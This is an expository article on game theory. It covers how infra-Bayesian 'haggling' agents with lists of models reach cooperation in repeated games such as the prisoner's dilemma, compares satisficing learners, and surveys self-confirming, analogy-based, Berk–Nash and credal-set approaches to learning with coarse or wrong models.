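Two hagglers always settle into a repeating pattern of play, which the post calls a stable cycle. Their lists of models are finite, so they eventually stop refuting models. From then on, each follows a fixed policy based on the state of one model, so their play repeats. If each model has at most ten states, the cycle is at most 100 rounds long. The proof doesn't determine which cycle they reach.

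### Haggling in the prisoner's dilemma

A player's demand is the value of the model they are currently following. The model "Bob always cooperates" has a value of 3 and is very simple, so it is on Alice's list. Bob has the same model of her. Both therefore start by defecting, which refutes both models in the first round. Next they might try models like "the other cooperates in nine rounds out of ten", under which a constant defector would earn 2.8. These also fail, because the other player is still defecting.

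The two payoffs in a round never add up to more than 4, so the players can't both get what they demand until their demands come down to that level. *infra bayesian haggling* expects the result to depend on how many ambitious models each player has to go through first. In this table, the one-in-ten rate is only an example:

| Alice's list compared with Bob's | Expected pattern | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
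|---|---|---|---|
| equally ambitious | both always cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| slightly less ambitious | Alice always cooperates, Bob defects in one round out of ten | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| much less ambitious (more likely) | both always defect | 1 | 1 |
| much less ambitious (less likely) | Alice always cooperates, Bob defects in every second round | 1 | 2.5 |

In the second row, Alice runs out of models worth 2 or more while Bob is still trying models worth 2.1. She is ready to accept 1.8, so he gets the better deal. If her list is much less ambitious, her demand falls to 1 while his is still far too high. Because the empty model is simple and nothing can refute it, she will then probably draw it and defect forever. Bob's models fail one after another until his demand falls to 1 as well.

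### How passwords synchronize the players

Even when their demands are compatible, the players have to try cooperating at the same time. If Alice follows a model worth 2 and cooperates while Bob is still defecting, the model fails immediately.

"Password" models give the players many chances to try cooperating at the same time. One such model is "once Alice has defected twice in a row, Bob cooperates for as long as she does". The two defections are the password, and until Alice has entered it, the model makes no prediction about what Bob does. If she makes a wrong move, she has to start the password again. Bob doesn't need to know that the password exists, because it only makes Alice wait a certain number of rounds before she tests whether he will cooperate.

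Suppose both players are down to models worth 2 and all their passwords consist of defections. Alice draws a password of two moves and then one of four, while Bob draws one of four moves and then one of two. C stands for cooperation and D for defection:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | D | D | C | D | D | D | D | C |
| Bob | D | D | D | D | C | D | D | C |

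Alice's first model fails in round 3 and Bob's fails in round 5. In round 8 both finish their passwords and cooperate. Each sees exactly what their model predicted, so they go on cooperating forever. These models may still be false. For example, if Alice defected later and entered her password again, Bob might not go back to cooperating, but her model gives her no reason to try this.

### Two conjectures

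The first conjecture is about games like the stag hunt, in which one outcome is best for everyone. If password models make up at least a fixed share of each player's prior and vary enough in length, the players should reach the best outcome with a probability that approaches 1 as their models are allowed more states.

The reasoning rests on a rough count. Suppose models have up to 20 states, a failed model usually lasts at least 20 rounds, and one draw in ten is a password model. Each player then finishes a new password about every 200 rounds. Two players have 200 × 200 = 40,000 possible combinations of finishing times within 200 rounds, but each has about a million passwords to try, so they should coincide long before they run out of passwords. With ten states, there would be 10,000 combinations and only about a thousand passwords, so they might run out first.

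The passwords have to vary in length because two players whose passwords always took equally long could stay out of step forever. Drawing all passwords with equal probability wouldn't give much variety, since about half of all passwords of up to 20 moves have exactly 20. The argument also assumes that passwords of different lengths are tied in value. With discounting, a longer password is worth slightly less, so a player who compared values exactly would try passwords in a fixed order instead of drawing them at random.

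The prisoner's dilemma is harder, because players may accidentally refute many passwords before their demands become compatible. For example, if Alice plays D, D, C while testing another model and Bob defects in the third round, she rules out the password D, D. Deals in which Bob defects every tenth round also require both players to be at the same point in the ten-round cycle. The post suggests password models that tolerate small deviations.

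According to the second conjecture, every stable cycle in a two-player game is one of two kinds. Either it is close to Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for the other, or one player gets only their maximin payoff and the other plays a best response to that player's strategy. Mutual defection is of the second kind. Even if true, the conjecture doesn't determine how the players divide the gains, since an efficient outcome of the prisoner's dilemma can give Alice anything from 1 to 2.5. It also rules out nothing in matching pennies, where every outcome is Pareto-efficient because one player's gain is the other's loss.

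If both players favour simple models, simple outcomes should be more likely. The post compares this with Schelling points, solutions that people choose because they stand out. For example, if three people win a prize only if they all put the letters A, B and C in the same order, most of them choose ABC.

Kosoy, who guided the work and said she was hardly impartial, later reviewed *infra bayesian haggling* and considers it a potentially important step. The folk theorems allow a repeated game to have Nash equilibria that are good or bad for the players, whereas haggling between two players would typically lead to a Pareto-efficient result. But she described the argument as informal, without "even a rigorous conjecture at present". Conditions such as "varying enough" would first need precise definitions. She sees two ways to complete the theory. One is to make Pareto efficiency an explicit goal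 and find efficient algorithms that reach it. The more ambitious way is to show that it follows from requirements that make sense for a single agent, such as low regret against the value of any true model.

### Why three players can do worse

With three or more players, some can settle on a deal without the others. *infra bayesian haggling* gives two examples. In the first, three players share a cake, and each names one of the others as a partner. If two name each other, they get 5/12 each and the third gets nothing. If the choices form a circle, so that no two players name each other, everyone gets 1/3.

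All three start by demanding 5/12, since that is the most anyone can get. They keep trying until two of them happen to form a pair, and these two never change again. The outcome is Pareto-efficient, because any change would hurt at least one of the partners. But before the game, each player has a two-in-three chance of being in the pair, so the expected payoff from looking for a partner is 2/3 × 5/12 = 5/18, about 0.28, which is less than each would have expected if everyone had avoided pairing up.

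In the second example, even the final outcome is inefficient. Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3, with these results:

| Requests (Alice, Bob, Charlie) | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3 |
| 2, 2, anything | 2, 2, 0 |
| any others | 0, 0, 0 |

All three begin by asking for 3 and get nothing. If they lower their demands at about the same rate, Alice and Bob soon both ask for 2. This secures them 2 each whatever Charlie does, so they stop lowering their demands, and Charlie gets nothing. All three would have been better off with 3, 3 and 1, but Charlie would have had to drop to 1 while the other two were still asking for 3.

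In the post, Kosoy expects a group to lock in whenever its members can guarantee what they demand, whatever the outsiders do. The group can't protect itself by randomizing, because its members follow fixed cycles that outsiders can match. Kosoy doesn't know whether every game with more than two players has a Pareto-efficient outcome of this kind.

### Haggling without models

Researchers have proved that simpler agents, which have a target payoff but no model of the other player, can end up cooperating. The approach builds on Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, or searching only until something is good enough. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) studied two-action games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Each player has an aspiration level and may switch actions only when a payoff falls short of it. The aspiration gradually follows the player's payoffs and occasionally receives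 a small random shock. If the aspiration adapts slowly enough and shocks are rare enough, both players eventually cooperate most of the time.

*Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma* (Stimpson and Goodrich, 2003) extended a version of this rule to more players and actions. A player repeats its last action if the payoff met its aspiration, and otherwise picks an action at random. The aspiration then becomes λ times its old value plus (1−λ) times the payoff, where λ is close to 1.

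Suppose Alice and Bob both start with an aspiration of 3 and λ is 0.99. While both aspirations are above 2, no pair of moves satisfies both players, so they keep changing their actions and their aspirations fall. After roughly 100 rounds, the aspirations drop below 2, and mutual cooperation becomes good enough for both. On average, they reach it by chance about eight rounds later, and then repeat it forever. They are unlikely to settle for mutual defection, because they average about 1.25 a round while searching, which keeps their aspirations above 1.

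*Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2004) proves that players who all use this rule reach a nearly Pareto-efficient outcome with a probability as close to 1 as desired, provided their aspirations start high enough and fall slowly enough. The theorem covers a large class of games, including the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and battle of the sexes, but excludes some games in which a player can settle for a safe payoff that is good but not the best. *Satisficing Leads to Cooperation in Mutual Interests Games* has a similar result, under certain assumptions about random shocks, for games in which one outcome is best for everyone. This is close to the first haggling conjecture, but for players without models.

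The simple rule is less safe than haggling with models. In a game from *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008), Alice has a safe action that always gives her at least 2 and a risky one that gives her either 4 or −9. An opponent who can see her aspiration and her next action can exploit her by "pumping". He lets her settle on the safe action and gives her more than 2 until her aspiration rises. When the safe action no longer satisfies her, she tries the risky one, and he makes sure she gets −9. Her aspiration then falls, and he repeats the process. Making her aspiration change more slowly reduces the damage in this game, but in other games she may end up permanently satisfied with less than she could guarantee herself.

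Crandall and Goodrich fixed this with a variant called SALT, in which the aspirations also make learned jumps. It secures nearly the pure maximin payoff against any opponent and reaches efficient outcomes against itself in most games. A haggler with models can secure more, because it gets the value of any true model on its list, including models of how Bob reacts to earlier rounds.

Larger groups make cooperation harder here too. The 2008 analysis describes "collusion" events, in which some players satisfy one another and settle on their choices before the rest do. In simulations by Stimpson and Goodrich, each player divided resources between themselves and the group. On a scale from 0 for complete selfishness to 1 for full cooperation, the average reward was high for two players but approached 0.5, the level of random play, as the number of players grew towards ten. Noise is another shared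 weakness, and *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) reports that earlier work on aspiration-based learning had not examined noisy payoffs.

### Does it pay to be stubborn?

If a player with fewer ambitious models gets a worse deal, Alice's designer has a reason to give her more of them. This helps only if Bob's designer doesn't do the same. If both designers add equally many, the players should still end up cooperating, but later. With γ = 0.999, an extra 1,000 rounds of mutual defection at the start reduces their discounted average payoff from 2 to about 1.37. The loss from this delay becomes negligible as γ approaches 1, so nothing in the theory discourages this kind of escalation.

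Alice can do even better against a haggler by not haggling. Suppose she repeats a cycle of three cooperations and two defections for as long as Bob always cooperates. If he ever defects, she defects until he has cooperated five times in a row, and then restarts the cycle. Bob can average at most 1.2 points a round against this strategy, which he gets by always cooperating. A defection gains him at most one point immediately, but he then has to cooperate for five rounds with no payoff to restart the cycle. If he never restarts it, he averages at most 1 point a round from then on.

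Alice's strategy is a resettable machine with ten states. If it is on Bob's list, Proposition 1 guarantees that he gets close to 1.2 when he is patient enough, so he must cooperate in nearly every round. Alice then averages 2.4, more than the 2 she could expect from bargaining with him as an equal. She can raise her demand to almost 2.5, above which Bob would get less than the 1 he can secure by defecting.

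If both designers can choose between a haggler and this fixed strategy, patient players get roughly these payoffs (Alice's first):

| | Bob haggles | Bob insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice haggles** | 2, 2 | 1.2, 2.4 |
| **Alice insists** | 2.4, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

The 2, 2 entry depends on the unproved claim that equal hagglers end up cooperating. The other entries follow from Proposition 1 and the rules of the strategy. When two insisters meet, both defect in round 4, and each then waits forever for the other to cooperate.

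The designers are therefore playing a game of chicken. Insisting is the best response to a haggler, and haggling is the best response to an insister, so two hagglers are not in equilibrium if their designers can choose freely. A similar problem arises with the "leader" algorithm that Michael Littman and Peter Stone designed in 2001 to teach best-responding players to reach efficient outcomes. Crandall and Goodrich point out that it doesn't necessarily work when both players use it.

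Alice could try to find out which kind of Bob she is facing before deciding whether to insist, but no method can always succeed. Crandall's *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* proposes a benchmark called disappointment, which a player minimizes by earning as much as possible against the opponent at hand, and notes that no algorithm can guarantee eliminating it in general.

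## What happens when agents settle on models that are too coarse or wrong?

Learning agents can settle into stable play that is not a Nash equilibrium, because nothing they observe makes them correct their models. Economists have defined three equilibria of this kind. In a self-confirming equilibrium, players are right about everything they observe but may be wrong about what they never try. In an analogy-based expectation equilibrium, they know only averages over groups of situations. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, they rely on whichever of their wrong models fits the data best. All these players make a definite guess about what they don't know, whereas an agent with a credal set considers a range of possibilities and prepares for the worst. Either approach can do better, depending on the situation.

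### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Nash equilibrium requires players to best respond to their beliefs and to have correct beliefs about each other. Fudenberg and Levine, in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993), kept the first requirement but required beliefs to be correct only along the actual course of play.

Suppose Alice and Bob play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each defects in the first round and then copies the other's last move, but believes that the other will defect whatever happens. Both defect forever, as expected, and defecting is a best response to what they believe. But if Alice cooperated in every round, she would get 0 in the first round and 2 in every later one. With γ = 0.9, her discounted average would be 1.8, compared with the 1 she gets now, so the two are not in Nash equilibrium. Neither finds out, because they would have to cooperate to discover the mistake, and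 each expects cooperating to lose them a point.

Fudenberg and Levine (2008) compare such mistakes with those of a government that misjudges a new policy. Once the government adopts the policy, it learns from the results that it was wrong. In a bad self-confirming equilibrium, the false belief leads players to avoid the action that would disprove it, so they leave the equilibrium only if they experiment enough.

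As in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, the visible play of these two still matches a Nash equilibrium, the one in which both always defect. With three players, the visible outcome can fail to match any Nash equilibrium. Suppose Alice and Bob earn 1 each from a partnership that either can end by leaving. If one leaves, Charlie rules in favour of Alice or Bob without knowing who left. The player who left gets 3 if Charlie favours them and 0 otherwise. Alice expects Charlie to favour Bob, and Bob expects him to favour Alice, so both stay and Charlie never rules.

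Alice and Bob can't both be right. Alice should leave if Charlie would favour her with a probability above 1/3, and Bob should leave if that probability is below 2/3, so at least one of them should leave whatever the probability is. If Charlie knew who had left, he could always rule against that player, and both would be right to stay. Fudenberg and Levine gave conditions on beliefs that were supposed to guarantee a Nash outcome, but Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample to one of their theorems and repaired the theorem with a stricter condition.

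### Knowing only averages

*Analogy-based Expectation Equilibrium* (Jehiel, 2005) studies players who sort situations into groups. Each player knows how often the others take each action across a group, assumes they act with these frequencies in every situation in the group, and plays a best response. In equilibrium the frequencies are correct on average across the group, with each situation weighted by how often it arises.

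An example from a later survey, Jehiel's *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, works with the payoffs of chicken. Pairs of drivers meet equally often at two narrow bridges. At the east bridge, the left lane leads to a waiting place and the right lane onto the bridge. At the west bridge, it is the other way round. Giving way earns a driver 6 if the other also gives way and 2 if not, while driving on earns 7 or 0. Suppose everyone gives way at both bridges. Alice's choice then depends on how her records group the bridges:

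| Alice's records | Her forecast that the other gives way | Expected from giving way | Expected from driving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bridges together: 50% take the left lane | 50% | 4 | 3.5 |
| Each bridge separately | 100% | 6 | 7 |

She gives way if her records are pooled and drives on if they are separate. If all drivers have pooled records, they all give way, half of them take the left lane, and the records stay correct. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, since any driver could gain 1 by driving on. But each driver gets 6, compared with about 4.67 in the Nash equilibrium where all drivers randomize.

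The advantage is fragile because a few drivers with separate records would drive on and earn nearly 7. Such drivers would keep doing better than the rest until they made up a third of the traffic, when both groups would average about 4.67. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020) also finds that coarse thinking can survive because it sustains cooperation, and calculates the shares at which coarse and rational players earn the same.

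### Cooperating and being deceived

Averages matter more when players move in turn. In the centipede game, Alice and Bob alternate between taking, which ends the game, and passing, which increases the total payoff. Suppose there are ten turns and Alice goes first. Whoever takes on turn k gets k + 2, and the other gets k − 1. If nobody takes, Alice gets 13 and Bob gets 10.

Bob should take on turn 10, since he gets 12 by taking and 10 by passing. Alice should therefore take on turn 9, and the same reasoning leads back to the first turn, where she takes 3 and Bob gets nothing. Suppose instead that each player knows only the other's overall rate of passing. In one equilibrium, Alice always passes and Bob takes on turn 10. He passes on four of his five turns, so Alice forecasts that he will pass with probability 0.8. On turn 9 she expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 9 = 12.2 from passing, more than the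 11 she could take. Bob has learned that she always passes, so he waits for his last turn. Alice gets 9 and Bob gets 12. Alice's forecast leads her to make a mistake, since she would have earned two more by taking on turn 9, but both players do far better than under the usual reasoning.

A better-informed player can exploit the same kind of mistake. Jehiel describes a game in which an expert repeatedly advises someone, and one piece of advice matters much more than the others. The listener knows only how often honest and dishonest experts tell the truth overall, so a dishonest expert can build trust with truthful advice and lie in the important one. In an experiment by David Ettinger and Jehiel, participants used this tactic far more often than standard theory predicts, and it earned them more on average than the other tactics they chose.

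Missing records can also make players mistake a correlation for a cause. Spiegler's *News and Archival Information in Games* (2018) gives an example based on a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Sometimes both players have complete records of past games, and at other times neither can see how the other player's records affected that player's choice. In one equilibrium, players with complete records defect and those with incomplete records cooperate.

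Past actions then always match, so a player with incomplete records concludes that cooperating makes the other player cooperate. She expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, although defecting would earn her 4. Spiegler's players accept a correlation only when they have direct evidence of it, and this conclusion is the simplest explanation of their evidence. The conclusion depends on players not understanding that both choose at the same time. Always defecting is also an equilibrium.

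### Where the groups come from

Jehiel's survey gives three reasons why players group situations together. They may only receive coarse records, as when an auction site publishes past bids without describing the bidders. They may group situations by what stands out to them, for example by judging people by their type and ignoring their circumstances. Or they may simplify detailed records to make learning easier. Very small groups contain too few observations for a reliable average, while very large ones mix situations that have little in common.

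The first and last of these have some experimental support. Steffen Huck, Jehiel and a colleague gave participants in two games either pooled or separate records of past play. Choices largely matched the theory. When participants received raw data that were hard to process, some also relied on simple averages.

Explaining which groups players would choose is harder. Jehiel and Giacomo Weber let players sort games into a fixed number of groups, placing each game in the group whose average is closest to how opponents play in that game. But the grouping affects how people play, which changes the averages, so some games have no stable grouping unless players randomize. *Machine-Learning to Trust* (2025) lets the number of groups vary and weighs it against prediction error in a game of trust. In its symmetric equilibria, cooperative behaviour never lowers the other player's rate of cooperation.

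In *Cross-Validation Equilibrium* (2026), players group situations together and choose the grouping that best predicts data held back from the sample. If one of the available groupings separates every situation, play approaches Nash equilibrium as sampling noise disappears, even though players may not choose that grouping. Coarse groupings are therefore harmless in some games, provided the players could have chosen finer ones.

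### The best of the wrong models

A Bayesian agent may have detailed records but no hypothesis that matches them. Esponda and Pouzo's *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) describes where such agents can settle. Each player has a set of models, all of which may be wrong, and equilibrium requires two things:

- The player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs.
- Their beliefs give weight only to the models with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from what really happens under the strategies in use. This divergence is the average amount by which a model's log loss exceeds that of the true probabilities.

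The best-fitting model may lead to a bad choice. Suppose Bob keeps 70 percent of his promises, but Alice considers only two models, under which he keeps 99 percent or 20 percent. The divergences are about 0.78 and 0.58, so the 20 percent model fits better, although 99 is closer to 70. If Bob keeps 70 of 100 promises, that record is about 300 million times as likely under the 20 percent model, because someone who keeps 99 percent of his promises would almost never break 30 out of 100. If Alice gains 1 when she relies on a promise that Bob keeps and loses 1 when he breaks it, she stops relying on him and gives up an average of 0.4 per promise.

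The equilibrium is named partly after the statistician Robert Berk, who showed in 1966 that a Bayesian's beliefs concentrate on the best-fitting models when the process behind the data is fixed. In a game, the data also depend on what the player does. According to *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026), in many learning problems, if a player cares only about the current round and their actions converge, the limit must be a Berk–Nash equilibrium action. The result doesn't guarantee convergence, and learning can't reach some of these equilibria. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) narrows the possible end points further for models described by a continuous range of parameters.

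Experimenting can free players from a self-confirming equilibrium, but it may not help if their models are too coarse. Suppose Bob plays tit for tat, while every model Alice considers has him cooperating with some fixed probability whatever she does. Defecting is her best response to all of these models, so both defect, and the best-fitting model is that he never cooperates. If she tries cooperating in one round in ten, Bob also cooperates in one round in ten, always right after she does. The best-fitting model is now that he cooperates 10 percent of the time, and she still prefers to defect. She sees evidence that he reacts to her, but none of her models includes such a reaction. With a model that has just one condition, that Bob cooperates if she did so last round, she could earn 2 a round.

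Esponda and Pouzo proved that in a class of games, the analogy-based equilibria are exactly the Berk–Nash equilibria of players who wrongly believe that others behave the same way throughout each group. The same behaviour can therefore arise because players have coarse records or because they refuse to consider finer models, and better records would correct it only in the first case.

### Being wrong about each other's mistakes

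One player's mistake also changes what the others do, and so what everyone learns. Murooka and Yamamoto (2021), in *Misspecified Bayesian Learning by Strategic Players*, study two players who can't see each other's actions and learn about an unknown quantity, such as the quality of a joint project, from noisy results. One player is wrong about a fixed feature of the situation, such as his own ability. In the long run, he settles on whatever estimate of quality makes his predicted average result match the actual average. If he overrates his ability, he may blame disappointing results on the project.

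When both players know about the mistake, its effect on his action is 1/(1 − b₁b₂) times what it would be if the other player never reacted. b₁ and b₂ measure how much each player's long-run best response changes with the other's action. If both are 1/2, or both are −1/2, the multiplier is 4/3. If one is 1/2 and the other is −1/2, it is 0.8. So interaction makes the effect of the mistake larger when b₁ and b₂ have the same sign. These results hold for players who consider only the current round and correctly predict each other's actions.

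One player's mistake can have very different effects depending on whether the other player knows about it. Murooka and Yamamoto give an example in which Bob's overconfidence raises his payoff if Alice knows about it and lowers it if she doesn't. Suppose output is the project's quality times the total effort. Alice puts in 5 and thinks Bob does too, but he puts in only 3. If the quality is 1, output is 8, and Alice concludes that the quality is 0.8. She judged her own abilities correctly but now underestimates the project's quality, which may change how much effort she puts in.

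### Guesses compared with worst cases

An agent with a credal set can act differently on the same incomplete knowledge. Suppose Alice and Bob play matching pennies equally often at two tables. Alice wins 1.2 if both show heads at the first table or both show tails at the second. She wins 1 for any other match and loses 1 for a mismatch. She knows only that Bob shows heads half the time overall.

If she assumes that this holds at each table, she shows heads at the first and tails at the second, expecting 0.1 a round. Bob has separate records for each table, so he shows tails at the first and heads at the second. Her average is still correct, but she loses 1 every round. She would notice the error if she looked at her losses, but the theory assumes that she relies on the records. A credal set representing the same knowledge allows any rate of heads at the first table, provided the rate at the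 second balances it. Alice can then show heads with probability 0.476 at the first table and tails with the same probability at the second. This earns her about 0.05 a round on average, whatever Bob does.

The approaches protect players to different degrees:

| Approach | Payoff guarantee | What the player can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming equilibrium | at least the maximin payoff | gains from actions never tried |
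| Analogy-based equilibrium | none in general | anything that depends on differences within a group |
| Berk–Nash equilibrium | none in general | anything that depends on patterns outside the models |
| Credal set | the value of the model, if it is true | gains that depend on better luck than the worst case |

Self-confirming players are guaranteed at least their maximin payoff because a best response to any belief has an expected payoff at least that high under that belief, and their forecasts of what actually happens are right. When beliefs are only averages or best fits, players may never get the payoff they expect. According to *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), Berk–Nash players are unaware that all their models might be wrong and take no precautions against it. Credal sets can also be wrong, but an agent that keeps the empty model on its list always has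 one true model to rely on.

Caution lowers both players' payoffs in the centipede game. In 2015, Pierpaolo Battigalli and colleagues proposed a version of self-confirming equilibrium in which players prepare for the worst case that fits their records. Alice might know only that Bob passes 80 percent of the time. In the worst case, he does all his taking on turn 10, so she takes on turn 9. Bob's records are then consistent with her taking on turn 9, so he takes on turn 8, and cooperation unravels back to the first turn. The players get 3 and 0, instead of the 9 and 12 they got by averaging.

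Jehiel reports that when participants in an experiment learned only the overall rate of passing, their behaviour was closer to averaging than to this worst-case play. He also sees no reason to believe that all people are so cautious, and points out that finding every theory that fits the records can be hard. These objections apply more to credal sets as a description of people than to their use in designing agents. A designed agent doesn't have to merge everything it can't rule out into one large set. If Alice used the separate model "Bob passes on his first four turns if Alice keeps passing", she could wait until turn 9 and take 11. This would stop working once Bob learned to take on turn 8.
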